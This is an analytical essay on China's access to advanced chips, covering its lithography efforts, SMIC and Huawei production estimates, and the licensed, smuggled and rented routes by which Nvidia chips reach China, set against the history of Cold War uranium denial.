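Other parts come from abroad. According to Reuters' sources, the team salvages components from older ASML machines, buys parts from ASML's suppliers through secondhand markets, and uses restricted parts from Nikon and Canon. *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026) reports that ASML has categorically denied shipping to China any EUV system or any component designed specifically for one. Salvage may be enough for a prototype, but it can't supply dozens of identical machines. The prototype is therefore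 good evidence that Chinese engineers understand how EUV works, but much weaker evidence that China can make the parts.

Langdao Silex, a start-up founded in 2024, is working on one of those parts, the EUV light source, and showed a prototype in Shanghai in October 2026. The company says 90 per cent of the components are Chinese, and staff at the exhibition expected mass production in three to five years. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* points out that a lithography machine needs more than a light source.

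The source is also far too weak for a factory. Langdao's product page lists more than 15 watts of power and more than 100 hours of continuous running, according to EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026). ASML needed 250 watts to expose 125 wafers an hour in 2018. If speed were proportional to power, a 15-watt machine would expose seven or eight wafers an hour, and about 30 of them would be needed to match one of ASML's current machines.

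Langdao may be even further behind than that comparison suggests. ASML's figure counts the light that leaves the source for the rest of the machine, but Langdao does not say where it took its measurement. If it measured at the plasma, much less light would reach the wafer. Langdao describes the model as a low-power source. Such sources can be useful for inspecting masks and testing mirrors, which China also needs to learn to do.

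### What SMIC prints on imported machines

China mass-produces advanced chips with immersion machines that ASML sold it. SMIC had started shipping 7-nanometre-class chips by 2022. It was using a second version of the process to make chips for Huawei's phones in late 2023, and was using a third version, called N+3, in late 2025.

Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, took apart the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone chip made on N+3. They found that SMIC packs transistors about as densely as TSMC does with its N6 process, which dates from 2020. The transistors' fins, thin ridges of silicon that carry the current, repeat about every 32 nanometres, far too closely for SMIC's older immersion machines to print directly. Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC prints lines that repeat every 128 nanometres and then uses thin films to double their number twice.

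Some of the wiring on this chip is finer than in Intel's newest processors, which Intel makes with EUV. Ahmad and Wagner warn against reading much into that. N+3 is more complicated and expensive than N6, and the phone chip performs about as well as the chips in leading Android phones did three years earlier. Huawei's fastest processor core draws 4.5 watts, while a low-power Apple core does 20 per cent more integer work on 1 watt. Much of that gap comes from the manufacturing process, and part of it from Huawei's designs.

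The comparison is less favourable to SMIC for AI chips, because Nvidia uses a newer TSMC process. The research group Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's N+3 process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the process behind Nvidia's Rubin chips fits about 224 million. It expects SMIC's next version to be only about 20 per cent denser than N+3.

Estimates of SMIC's yield look contradictory until one allows for the size of the chip. AEI gave a figure as low as 20 per cent, whereas Epoch AI works through an example in which 70 per cent of Huawei's phone chips are good. Both could be right. Defects land more or less at random on a wafer, so a large die (a single piece of silicon cut from the wafer) is more likely to catch one than a small die:

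yield = e^(−defects per unit area × die area)

A yield of 70 per cent on a phone chip of 137 square millimetres implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At the same defect rate, larger dies would have much lower yields.

| Die | Area | Dies on a wafer | Yield | Good dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei phone chip | 137 mm² | about 460 | 70% | about 320 |
| Die for the Ascend 950 | 400 mm² | about 143 | 35% | about 50 |
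| Die for the Ascend 910C | 665 mm² | about 80 | 18% | about 14 |
| Near the largest a machine can print | 800 mm² | about 65 | 12% | about 8 |

Huawei's best Ascend AI chip in 2025 was the 910C, and in 2026 the company moved to the 950. Both chips join two dies, but the 950's dies are much smaller. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably made them smaller to improve yield. TSMC had made many of the 910C's dies, but Huawei now depends mostly on SMIC. By the figures above, the smaller dies give Huawei more than twice as much working silicon from each wafer.

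### From wafers to AI chips

The number of AI chips that a foundry can supply in a year follows from a short formula:

chips per year = 12 × wafers per month × dies per wafer × yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per chip

A wafer holds about 143 Ascend 950 dies, and each chip needs two good ones. Epoch AI assumes that 80 per cent of Huawei's chips survive packaging. If SMIC set aside 10,000 wafers a month for the Ascend 950, Huawei would get about 6.9 million chips a year multiplied by the yield (the fraction of dies that work).

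Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.07 million chips of the 950 family in 2026. The last column shows how many wafers that would take.

| Yield | Chips per year from 10,000 wafers a month | Wafers a month for 1.07 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7 million | 15,600 |
| 20% | 1.4 million | 7,800 |
| 35% | 2.4 million | 4,500 |
| 50% | 3.4 million | 3,100 |
| 70% | 4.8 million | 2,200 |

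SMIC seems to have far more wafers than Huawei's new AI chips require. The research firm SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated SMIC's capacity for chips of the 7-nanometre class and better at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. At a yield of 35 per cent, Huawei's chips would use less than a tenth of the 2026 capacity. Even if SemiAnalysis has overestimated the capacity by half and the yield is only 20 per cent, SMIC would have enough wafers.

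Other products also need these wafers. At the same defect rate, 40 million phone chips a year would use about 10,000 wafers a month. Cambricon, another Chinese designer of AI chips, is aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026 and also depends on SMIC, according to Tom's Hardware. But these orders would not use all the wafers, and Huawei is building its own factories.

The formula leaves out production time. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend chip takes about eight months to go from bare wafer to finished package, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC, Tom's Hardware reports. At that pace, a line that starts 10,000 wafers a month would have about 80,000 in progress at any moment, and capacity that SMIC adds after April would produce no finished chips until the following year. Engineers also wait longer to find out whether a change has worked, which slows learning.

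### The memory shortage

If SMIC has wafers to spare, something else must be limiting Huawei's production of AI chips. Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis agree that it is high-bandwidth memory, which is hard to make because a manufacturer has to stack many memory dies and connect them all without a fault.

SemiAnalysis put Huawei's output at about 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, according to The Decoder, and Epoch AI's figure for 2025 is nearly the same. For 2026, Epoch AI's central estimate is 1.5 million chips. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* repeats a lower figure from Bloomberg's sources, who said in 2025 that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million dies in 2026. That would be enough for about 800,000 chips at two dies each. Part of the difference may be that Huawei has since found a way to use ordinary memory.

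Epoch AI breaks the 1.5 million chips down by where their memory comes from.

| Memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Foreign high-bandwidth memory, from stockpiles and from smuggling in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| High-bandwidth memory smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Only about one chip in six has Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI acknowledges that the smuggling figures are highly speculative, but the stockpile is better established. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of memory before the American ban of December 2024 took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. The half of the output that uses slower memory is also less versatile, because those chips are better suited to processing a user's prompt than to generating the reply.

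Each Ascend chip is also much slower than one of Nvidia's. The most powerful version of the 950 does about half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. Nvidia's current B300 has nearly seven times the 950's peak speed, but the gap is smaller per dollar. If Huawei's chip costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's about $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar and about the same memory speed per dollar.

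Software puts Chinese AI chips further behind Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips.

Huawei's production for 2026 equals the computing power of about 880,000 H100 chips, and Nvidia's equals that of about 23 million. Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but they provide less than 4 per cent as much computing power, or 6 per cent at the top of Epoch AI's range.

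SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to start 100,000 wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory in 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that this would let Huawei make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028 using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. That is hardly more than Huawei makes in 2026 with the help of the stockpile of foreign memory, so for two years Chinese production would mostly replace foreign memory. By 2028, Nvidia's output could approach 100 million H100-equivalents.

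Epoch AI expects the weakness of each chip to matter more than the shortage of memory after that. To compensate, Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits, starting with phone chips in 2026 and reaching the Ascend line in 2030. American export controls don't explicitly cover many of the tools for this, such as the machines that bond one layer to another. The Dutch company Besi, the leading supplier of one type of bonding machine, made 45 per cent of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27 per cent in the first half of the year.

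### Does denial speed up self-supply?

Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, said in October 2026 that limiting the company's sales would only push Chinese rivals to build their own machines faster (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). He has an obvious interest in the question, because China supplied 27 per cent of ASML's revenue in 2025 (CSIS, *New Momentum, Old Problems*), or close to €9 billion.

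The dates give him some support. Washington began pressing the Netherlands to block EUV sales in 2018, and in 2019 China started a drive to recruit chip experts based abroad. Aishengna was founded in August 2023, two months after the Dutch government moved to restrict some immersion machines. After further American controls, China's third national chip fund made equipment a priority.

China wanted its own lithography machines long before anyone denied it ASML's. CSIS traces the effort to a 2006 national science plan that listed lithography as a strategic technology. For more than a decade afterward, China could buy almost any lithography machine except EUV models, and its own toolmakers achieved little. Export controls seem to have made the effort urgent.

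Dassen is probably right that denial increases China's effort, but it is much less clear whether it produces machines sooner, because the controls also took away things that toolmakers need. People involved in the Shenzhen project told Reuters that export restrictions had slowed China's progress towards self-sufficiency for years.

@lithos_graphein and Dassen both oppose tighter rules, but they make almost opposite predictions. In @lithos_graphein's view, continued sales of ASML's immersion machines keep Chinese toolmakers out of the market, and the chips made on those machines will gradually become obsolete, so the United States can wait.

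Events up to 2025 fit this argument. ASML kept selling, and Chinese toolmakers sold almost no immersion machines, though that may be because they had none that worked well enough to sell. Evidence since then goes against the idea that continued sales can keep a Chinese rival out forever. SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT were all due to receive Aishengna's machines while they could still buy from ASML. Congress has been discussing a ban since April 2026, and a foundry that fears losing access next year has a good reason to help a domestic supplier now.

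Other kinds of chipmaking equipment provide similar evidence. Chinese companies have built large businesses in etching and thin-film deposition equipment while foreign firms were still selling such machines in China. James reports that they now outsell the American company KLA in this equipment, although this is a weak comparison because KLA mainly makes inspection tools. In reply, @lithos_graphein argues that China's mistake is to treat lithography like the machinery it has already copied.

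China already has an estimated 350 immersion machines, worth more than $25 billion. @lithos_graphein also argues that if the MATCH Act stopped ASML from servicing them, Aishengna could take over the work, study the machines part by part and collect the data they produce. This is a real danger, but some of the copying has already started. The graduates in Shenzhen are taking DUV components apart, and Chinese auctions were selling older ASML equipment as recently as October 2025.

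Chinese factories have 350 machines and could already spare two or three to take apart and study. Doing so risks losing ASML's support, but a ban on servicing would remove that deterrent. It would also give a Chinese toolmaker its first large service business. But a dismantled machine can't make chips, and machines without ASML's spare parts and engineers will break down more often. Ending service would probably reduce China's chip output in the first few years and help its toolmakers later. Which effect matters more depends on how important those first years are.

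Supporters of tighter rules start with how the foreign lithography machines already installed in China are being used. Wccftech's *China's Chip Industry Depends on One Key Piece of Equipment from ASML* notes that SMIC makes its 7-nanometre-class chips on them and that China's memory makers rely on them to expand. This is the best supported of the competing claims. SMIC has relied on foreign lithography machines for every new version of its process since the controls began. @lithos_graphein agrees that Chinese factories kept making advanced chips with the Western machines they could still buy.

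Stopping new sales might not reduce China's output of AI chips much. If SMIC processes 60,000 advanced wafers a month, each wafer needs 60 immersion exposures, and a machine averages 150 exposures an hour around the clock (about half its top speed), SMIC would need some 33 machines, less than a tenth of those already in China. A ban on new machines would mainly slow the growth of memory production, where China's shortage is worse. To reduce the output of AI processors, the United States would also have to stop the servicing of machines already there.

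By the same arithmetic, Aishengna's plans look more significant than a comparison with ASML's sales suggests. If it delivers 25 machines by the end of 2027 and they run at a third of that average speed, they could do the work of about eight ASML machines, or a quarter of what SMIC's advanced lines need. That assumes they print accurately enough, which the factory trials have yet to show.

### Digging more rock and making better machines

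China's chip programme treats cost much as Soviet uranium mining did. CSIS describes a system that spends huge sums with little regard for efficiency, including an announced $43 billion for EUV, and often ties up money in projects that make no technical sense. State support also lets SMIC accept high costs and low yields that would be uneconomic for most chipmakers, according to Capstone's *The US' Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms*.

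SMIC can make up for low yields by starting more wafers, just as Wismut made up for poor ore in Saxony by digging more of it. A foundry that throws away two dies out of three needs to start three times as many wafers. Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory, along with more than 2.9 million dies made by TSMC, kept production going while Chinese suppliers expanded, much as the uranium that Soviet physicists found in German warehouses supplied the Soviet program while new mines opened. But the captured uranium was enough to fill the first Soviet reactors, and the new mines were producing well by the time the reactors needed more. Huawei needs new memory for every chip it makes, and its memory stockpile is running out before CXMT can replace it.

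Building lithography machines differs from mining uranium, where each mine produces ore whether or not the others do. When the mines at Jáchymov met only 60 per cent of their monthly plan, the Soviet Union still received that 60 per cent. A lithography machine with 60 per cent of its parts prints nothing, and even a complete one is of little use without photoresist. Wismut could also put hundreds of thousands of people to work with little training, whereas a few hundred people in the world may know how to make an EUV mirror, and assigning more people to the work does not quickly produce more experts.

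A lithography machine works only if all its essential components do, so their chances of success multiply, as they do across the steps of making a chip. If a machine depended on 20 difficult components and engineers had a 90 per cent chance of getting each one right, the machine would have only about a 12 per cent chance of working. That would rise to 36 per cent if the chance for each component were 95 per cent, and to 82 per cent if it were 99 per cent. Real components don't fail independently, and engineers can fix those that fail. Still, this helps to explain why two decades of Chinese spending on lithography have produced so little that factories can use. It also means that the lack of visible results is a poor guide to how much work remains, because most of the improvement comes when the last few components start to work.

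## How finished chips reach a country under export controls

Huawei's AI chips for 2026 have the combined computing power of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, so a few hundred thousand foreign chips make a large difference to China's total. Chinese companies buy some foreign chips under US government licences, get others through smugglers, and rent some in data centres outside China.

### The changing rules on legal sales

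The October 2022 controls stopped Nvidia from selling China its best chips, the A100 and the newer H100. Nvidia designed slower versions to stay within the limits, and a year later the Commerce Department widened the rules to cover those too. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was slower still. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025, allowed them again in July, and then announced that it would take a 15 per cent fee on them.

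The H200, which President Trump agreed to allow in December 2025, is a much bigger concession. Nvidia did not slow it down for China, and it does more than six times as much arithmetic per second as the H20. The terms are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. It covers chips below a certain "total processing performance", or TPP:

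TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

The H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The rule's ceiling is 21,000, which allows the H200 and AMD's rival chip, the MI325X, but excludes Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

An exporter has to certify that American customers will not wait longer for chips because of the sale. In total, it may ship China no more than half as many units of a product as it has shipped to customers in the United States. This limit is probably generous, since Americans had been buying H200s for well over a year. An independent laboratory also has to test the chips in the United States, so they pass through the country on their way from Taiwan, and the government collects a 25 per cent tariff when they enter. The government may require this route because the US Constitution forbids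 taxes on exports.

The rule still presumes denial for Chinese-owned companies outside China, so a Chinese firm could apply to buy H200s for Shanghai with some hope of success, but not for Singapore. One plausible reason is that this keeps the trade in one channel that American officials can watch.

Supporters of looser rules want to help American chipmakers compete and keep Chinese firms dependent on their chips, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. Opponents say the sales make up for shortages in China's own chip supply. Congress mostly sided with the opponents. Within a week of the new rule, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill to require licences for certain AI chips, as Roll Call (2026) reported.

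### Many licences, few deliveries

In November 2026 Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export control law to publish licensing records that are normally confidential. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips, and the Commerce Department had approved more than 879,000. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) gives the exact number approved. That many H200-class chips would provide about as much computing power as everything Huawei makes in 2026.

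The tables of approvals are dated 11 May 2026 and labelled "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). Two months later Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told the committee that shipments had begun but were "trivial" (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

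By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government. Its planning agency reviewed each purchase, and sizable deliveries began only in August, when ByteDance and Tencent received roughly 10,000 H200s each, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that regulators wanted most of the licensed chips kept in Hong Kong, where about 600,000 H200s were sitting in early November. It also reports that Chinese officials had told companies they could buy limited numbers for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, and should prefer Chinese chips for running them.

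On 17 November, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products of the H200's generation in the quarter ending 25 October, and had since stopped shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that she gave no reason. That quarter began in late July, after Kessler testified, so the two statements don't conflict. At $25,000 to $35,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy about 70,000 to 95,000 H200s.

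The Hong Kong stockpile of 600,000 Nvidia chips is harder to reconcile with the other figures. Selling them all would have brought Nvidia at least $15 billion in revenue, so most of them probably still belonged to Nvidia or its partners. American law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so chips stored there need a licence, and 600,000 looks high compared with the number licensed. AMD's share of the approvals was at least 300,000 chips, which leaves no more than about 580,000 for Nvidia. The department approved more buyers after May, which could account for the difference, or one of the two unnamed sources for the figure could have made a rough guess.

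China therefore gained very little computing power from American permission, mainly because of its own policy. That could change quickly, because the chips in Hong Kong are a short drive from the mainland. Together they have about two-thirds of the computing power that Huawei adds in 2026.

### Estimates of smuggling

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, and estimates vary widely. The best-known comes from Grunewald and Fist's 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group. It put the number smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That range is too wide to settle most disagreements about the controls.

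Trade statistics give a firmer but narrower figure. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, suggests smuggling as an explanation for the $3.2 billion gap, but claims only that the data are consistent with it. At about $40,000 for a chip and its share of a server, $3.2 billion would pay for some 80,000 chips. The estimate covers only shipments from Malaysia that Chinese customs recorded.

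Evidence from 2026 points to a larger trade. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, trade data and corporate records to show that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China. Nanos and colleagues estimate 1.5 gigawatts, which would be about 1.1 million H100s if each draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling.

Prosecutors have proved much less than that. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four federal cases since 2025 involving chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars, which at the same price is probably no more than 25,000 chips. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) mentions a single allegation of $2 billion. Court cases give only a low minimum for the amount of smuggling, because the agency that investigates it is small.

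Prices on China's unofficial market suggest that the controls still limit the supply of chips. AsiaOne reports that by the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) there, roughly three times its price a year earlier, and a server with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. Both prices come from one unnamed person. If they are right, smugglers can get the newest chips but cannot bring in nearly as many as Chinese companies want.

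Nvidia, by contrast, called smuggling "a drop in the bucket" after restricted B300 chips turned up in the network of state-owned China Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That is nearly true relative to Nvidia's own production, since 1.1 million smuggled H100s would be about 5 per cent of the computing power it produces in 2026. But they would provide more computing power than Huawei's entire output for the year.

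### Renting chips abroad

For years American law barely restricted the renting of chips abroad, because export controls apply when someone ships a product abroad, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. A customer in Beijing who logs in to use rented chips does none of these things.

The largest known example is Megaspeed, a company registered in Singapore with close ties to China. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald 2026) reports that it bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. At $40,000 a chip, that is about 115,000 chips. American investigators have also looked into whether Megaspeed sent some of the servers on to China.

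AI models can also carry evidence of the chips used to train them. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) says that in November 2026 researchers reported technical traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports such traces in every leading Chinese model. It also quotes Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer, who thinks the training may have taken place outside China. The traces can identify the type of chip but not the country it was in, so researchers can't use them to distinguish rented chips from smuggled ones.

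Some Chinese companies may also have bought Blackwell chips for their own foreign subsidiaries. The Commerce Department issued guidance on this possible loophole in May 2026. At the July hearing, Representative Bill Huizenga asked why the guidance let companies keep chips they had obtained through the loophole. Kessler answered that a company without a licence should report itself, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

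The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is the first serious attempt to stop companies headquartered in China from using advanced chips remotely. It still works by controlling the chips themselves, so anyone who exports or transfers them needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to such companies. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, puts the threshold for "significant" at a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. That is about 760 H200 chips, far fewer than the tens of thousands needed to train a leading model.

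Linked data centres count as one towards the threshold, so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading a Chinese customer's computing across several buildings. Taking on a Chinese customer later can also count as a transfer. The rule adds licence requirements for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies based in the United States.

The rule is weakest against chips that are already abroad. Operators who were serving Chinese companies before November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Losing access to future chips would deter a growing cloud company, but not one that has stopped buying. Morrison Foerster calls the government's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable, so courts may have to decide how far the law reaches.

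The Bureau of Industry and Security did not estimate how much rented computing the rule would affect, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). Technopolis News reports that the investment bank Jefferies expects the rule to cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue in 2027. Even the lower sum would buy about a million of Nvidia's current chips. Some of the lost sales would have been to customers with no link to China, but the forecast suggests that renting was becoming the largest of the three routes.

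### Adding up the three routes

The totals below are in H100-equivalents. The middle column counts only what trade data, company purchases or news reports of deliveries support directly, treating each chip as one H100. The right-hand column uses the higher estimates.

| Route | Directly supported | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200s | 30,000 | 95,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 80,000 | 1.1 million |
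| Chips rented abroad | 115,000 | 1.2 million |
| Total | about 225,000 | about 2.4 million |

The higher figure for rented chips is the least certain. It rests on Grunewald's judgement that smuggled and rented chips probably make up almost half of the computing power available to China. Huawei's output from 2024 to 2026 is equivalent to roughly 1.6 million H100s, if its earlier chips were on average as strong as those of 2026. If other Chinese chips and Nvidia's legal sales over the years bring this total to 2.5 million, "almost half" implies about 2.3 million smuggled and rented chips. Subtracting the smuggled chips leaves 1.2 million rented ones. Some chips may also be counted twice in the table, since investigators suspect that part of Megaspeed's stock ended up in China.

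The true total is probably nearer the higher figure, because the lower one includes just one smuggling route and one rental company. If so, Chinese companies can use more foreign computing power through these routes alone than Huawei has produced in three years, and by that measure the controls leak badly. But 2.4 million H100-equivalents is only about a tenth of what Nvidia makes in 2026, and most of Nvidia's output goes to China's competitors.

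A fourth source, graphics cards weak enough to comply with the controls, could soon matter too. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, at a combined list price of more than $35 billion. If each card did a tenth of an H100's work, the order would add 300,000 H100-equivalents, though graphics cards are better suited to running models than to training large ones.

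### How this differs from uranium

The United States has repeatedly agreed to let companies sell AI chips to China, and has taken a share of the money. The Combined Development Trust never sold uranium to the Soviet Union, though a small Lend-Lease shipment went there in 1943, before the Trust existed.

Diplomacy has loosened the controls too. In July 2026 Representative Gregory Meeks complained that the Commerce Department had added no Chinese company to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. He accused Trump of using export controls to bargain. Reuters reported that the department had held off blacklisting DeepSeek, CXMT (a memory chip maker) and more than 100 other companies to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, which can retaliate by withholding rare earths.

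Groves faced much less pressure of this kind, since the Trust bought the ore it wanted to deny to others. Nvidia has shareholders who want Chinese revenue, and it made about 9 per cent of its sales in China in its 2026 financial year, by Mills's figures.

The Soviet Union took all the uranium it could get, but China has turned away hundreds of thousands of H200s because it wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. It is giving up computing power now in the hope of needing less foreign supply later. As long as this policy lasts, American licences help Chinese AI less than they would if China took all the chips they allow. They also do little to keep China dependent on Nvidia, which was the main strategic argument for granting them.

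Chips are also far easier to smuggle. A server with eight H200s weighs about 130 kilograms and sells for about $900,000 on China's unofficial market. The same weight of uranium oxide, at the price that Nichols and Sengier agreed in 1942, was worth about $460, or perhaps $9,000 in today's money. A smuggler would have needed a ship to carry enough ore to be worthwhile, and governments controlled most of the mines. Nvidia sells millions of chips a year to private companies worldwide, and many of those chips pass through several owners.

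A smuggled chip is worth less to its new owner than captured uranium was to Kurchatov. It needs electricity, spare parts and software updates, and the owner can't easily ask Nvidia for repairs. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would need more than 800 megawatts, which Tom's Hardware reports the city can't supply. If chips last five years, a country with 2.4 million smuggled and rented chips has to replace almost half a million every year to keep the same number.

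Rented chips are the least secure, because their owner, or a government with influence over the owner, can cut the customer off at any time, whereas nobody could have recalled uranium from a Soviet reactor. Chinese companies rent so much computing power abroad that they now depend on countries that may follow American rules. The deadline in February will test how many of those countries do.

### Are chips still a chokepoint?

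Chatham House, a British research institute, argued in April 2026 that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint for AI. It gave three reasons. Demand is so strong that smuggling will outgrow enforcement. Developers increasingly improve their models through better algorithms and design, as DeepSeek did with synthetic data and more efficient use of memory. And countries benefit from AI by using it throughout the economy, where a small, cheap model may be good enough. It concluded that "any single point of control will be circumvented" and that governments should therefore add other controls, such as checking who uses advanced systems through the cloud.

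Chatham House's point about enforcement was a good one, and the evidence since then mostly supports it. Its criticism of Washington's inconsistency also still holds. Over the next seven months, the United States licensed more H200s, Nvidia shipped some and then stopped, and the Commerce Department imposed a sweeping rule on rentals.

The argument that better algorithms can replace the best chips is weaker. If Chinese laboratories no longer needed the best hardware, they would have little reason to pay triple for H200s or to train their leading models on banned Blackwell chips. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia after failing to train on Huawei's chips. American laboratories can use efficient algorithms too, and with more chips they can test more ideas and run more copies of the resulting models. Using AI across an economy also takes a great deal of computing power, because every query uses some.

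A chokepoint can be worth using for a few years even if it is temporary and leaks, so few supporters of the controls need to make the claim that Chatham House is partly arguing against. Chatham House's own proposal also depends on chips. A government can demand that cloud companies check their customers only if it has leverage over those companies, and under the November rule that leverage is the threat of cutting off their supply of Nvidia chips.

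## How much uranium a bomb needs and how much computing power a rival needs

A few hundred tons of uranium was nearly everything the Soviet Union needed for its first reactors, and so for its first bomb. A few hundred thousand smuggled chips give Chinese developers only a small part of what they want. A state can collect uranium slowly because the amount a bomb needs stays the same, but an AI developer needs more chips each year to keep up with rivals whose computing power is growing. The same rate of leakage can therefore defeat a policy of denying uranium but leave a policy of denying chips mostly effective.

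### Waiting for 100 tons

If a state can get hold of a constant share of the world's uranium output, the time it has to wait for a bomb's worth is easy to work out:

years = tons needed ÷ (share that escapes control × world output per year)

Groves took 100 tons as the smallest practicable stock and thought the Trust's countries had 97 per cent of current output. If the world produced, say, 1,000 tons a year, the remaining 3 per cent would leave 30 tons outside the Trust's control, and a state that got all of it would have 100 tons after about 3.3 years.

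Groves gave no tonnage for world output, but the Manhattan Project's purchases allow a rough estimate. The project acquired about 9,100 tons of uranium oxide between September 1942 and the end of 1946, or about 1,800 tons of uranium a year. If that was 97 per cent of the total, the other 3 per cent came to about 55 tons a year, and the wait falls to 1.8 years. This is probably too short, because some of that ore was mined before the war, so actual annual output was lower. Two to three years seems reasonable.

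Better enforcement lengthens the wait in proportion, so cutting the leak from 3 per cent to 1 per cent would triple it. But the wait always ends, and after that denying uranium can no longer prevent a first bomb.

The Soviet Union needed more than 100 tons of uranium, because its research reactor and its first production reactor together held 196. Filling them from the leak, at 55 tons a year, would have taken about three and a half years. But in the summer of 1945 the Soviets found some 250 tons in German warehouses, as much as the leak would have supplied in four and a half years.

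A country needs a minimum amount of uranium to build its first bomb and additional uranium for each bomb after that. Denying the Soviet Union uranium could therefore have kept limiting its number of weapons after 1949 if the mines in Saxony had not been growing so fast.

### A share of a growing supply

Suppose the leading developer reaches some level of capability, and a rival has only a fraction *r* of the leader's compute. Two things help the rival to get there later. Its compute grows, by a factor *g* each year if both sides grow at the same rate. The compute needed to reach that level also falls, by a factor *e* each year, as developers find better algorithms and data. The rival catches up with the leader's old level once these two factors have made up for the compute it lacks, so (*g* × *e*)^lag = 1/*r*. Taking logarithms gives

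lag in years = ln(1/*r*) ÷ ln(*g* × *e*)

A rival with 5 per cent of the leader's compute is 2.7 years behind if compute grows threefold a year and efficiency never improves. If efficiency also improves threefold a year, the lag is 1.4 years. The table gives the lag in months for other shares, with *g* equal to 3 throughout.

| Rival's share of the leader's compute | No efficiency gains | Threefold gains a year | Sixtyfold gains a year |
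|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 20% | 18 | 9 | 4 |
| 10% | 25 | 13 | 5 |
| 5% | 33 | 16 | 7 |
| 1% | 50 | 25 | 11 |

Leaks matter much less for chips than they did for uranium. With threefold gains, doubling the rival's share of compute, whether from 5 to 10 per cent or from 10 to 20, shortens its lag by only about four months, whereas doubling a leak of uranium halves the wait for a bomb. Stricter enforcement is also unlikely to achieve a great deal, since halving the rival's share adds only about four months to its lag.

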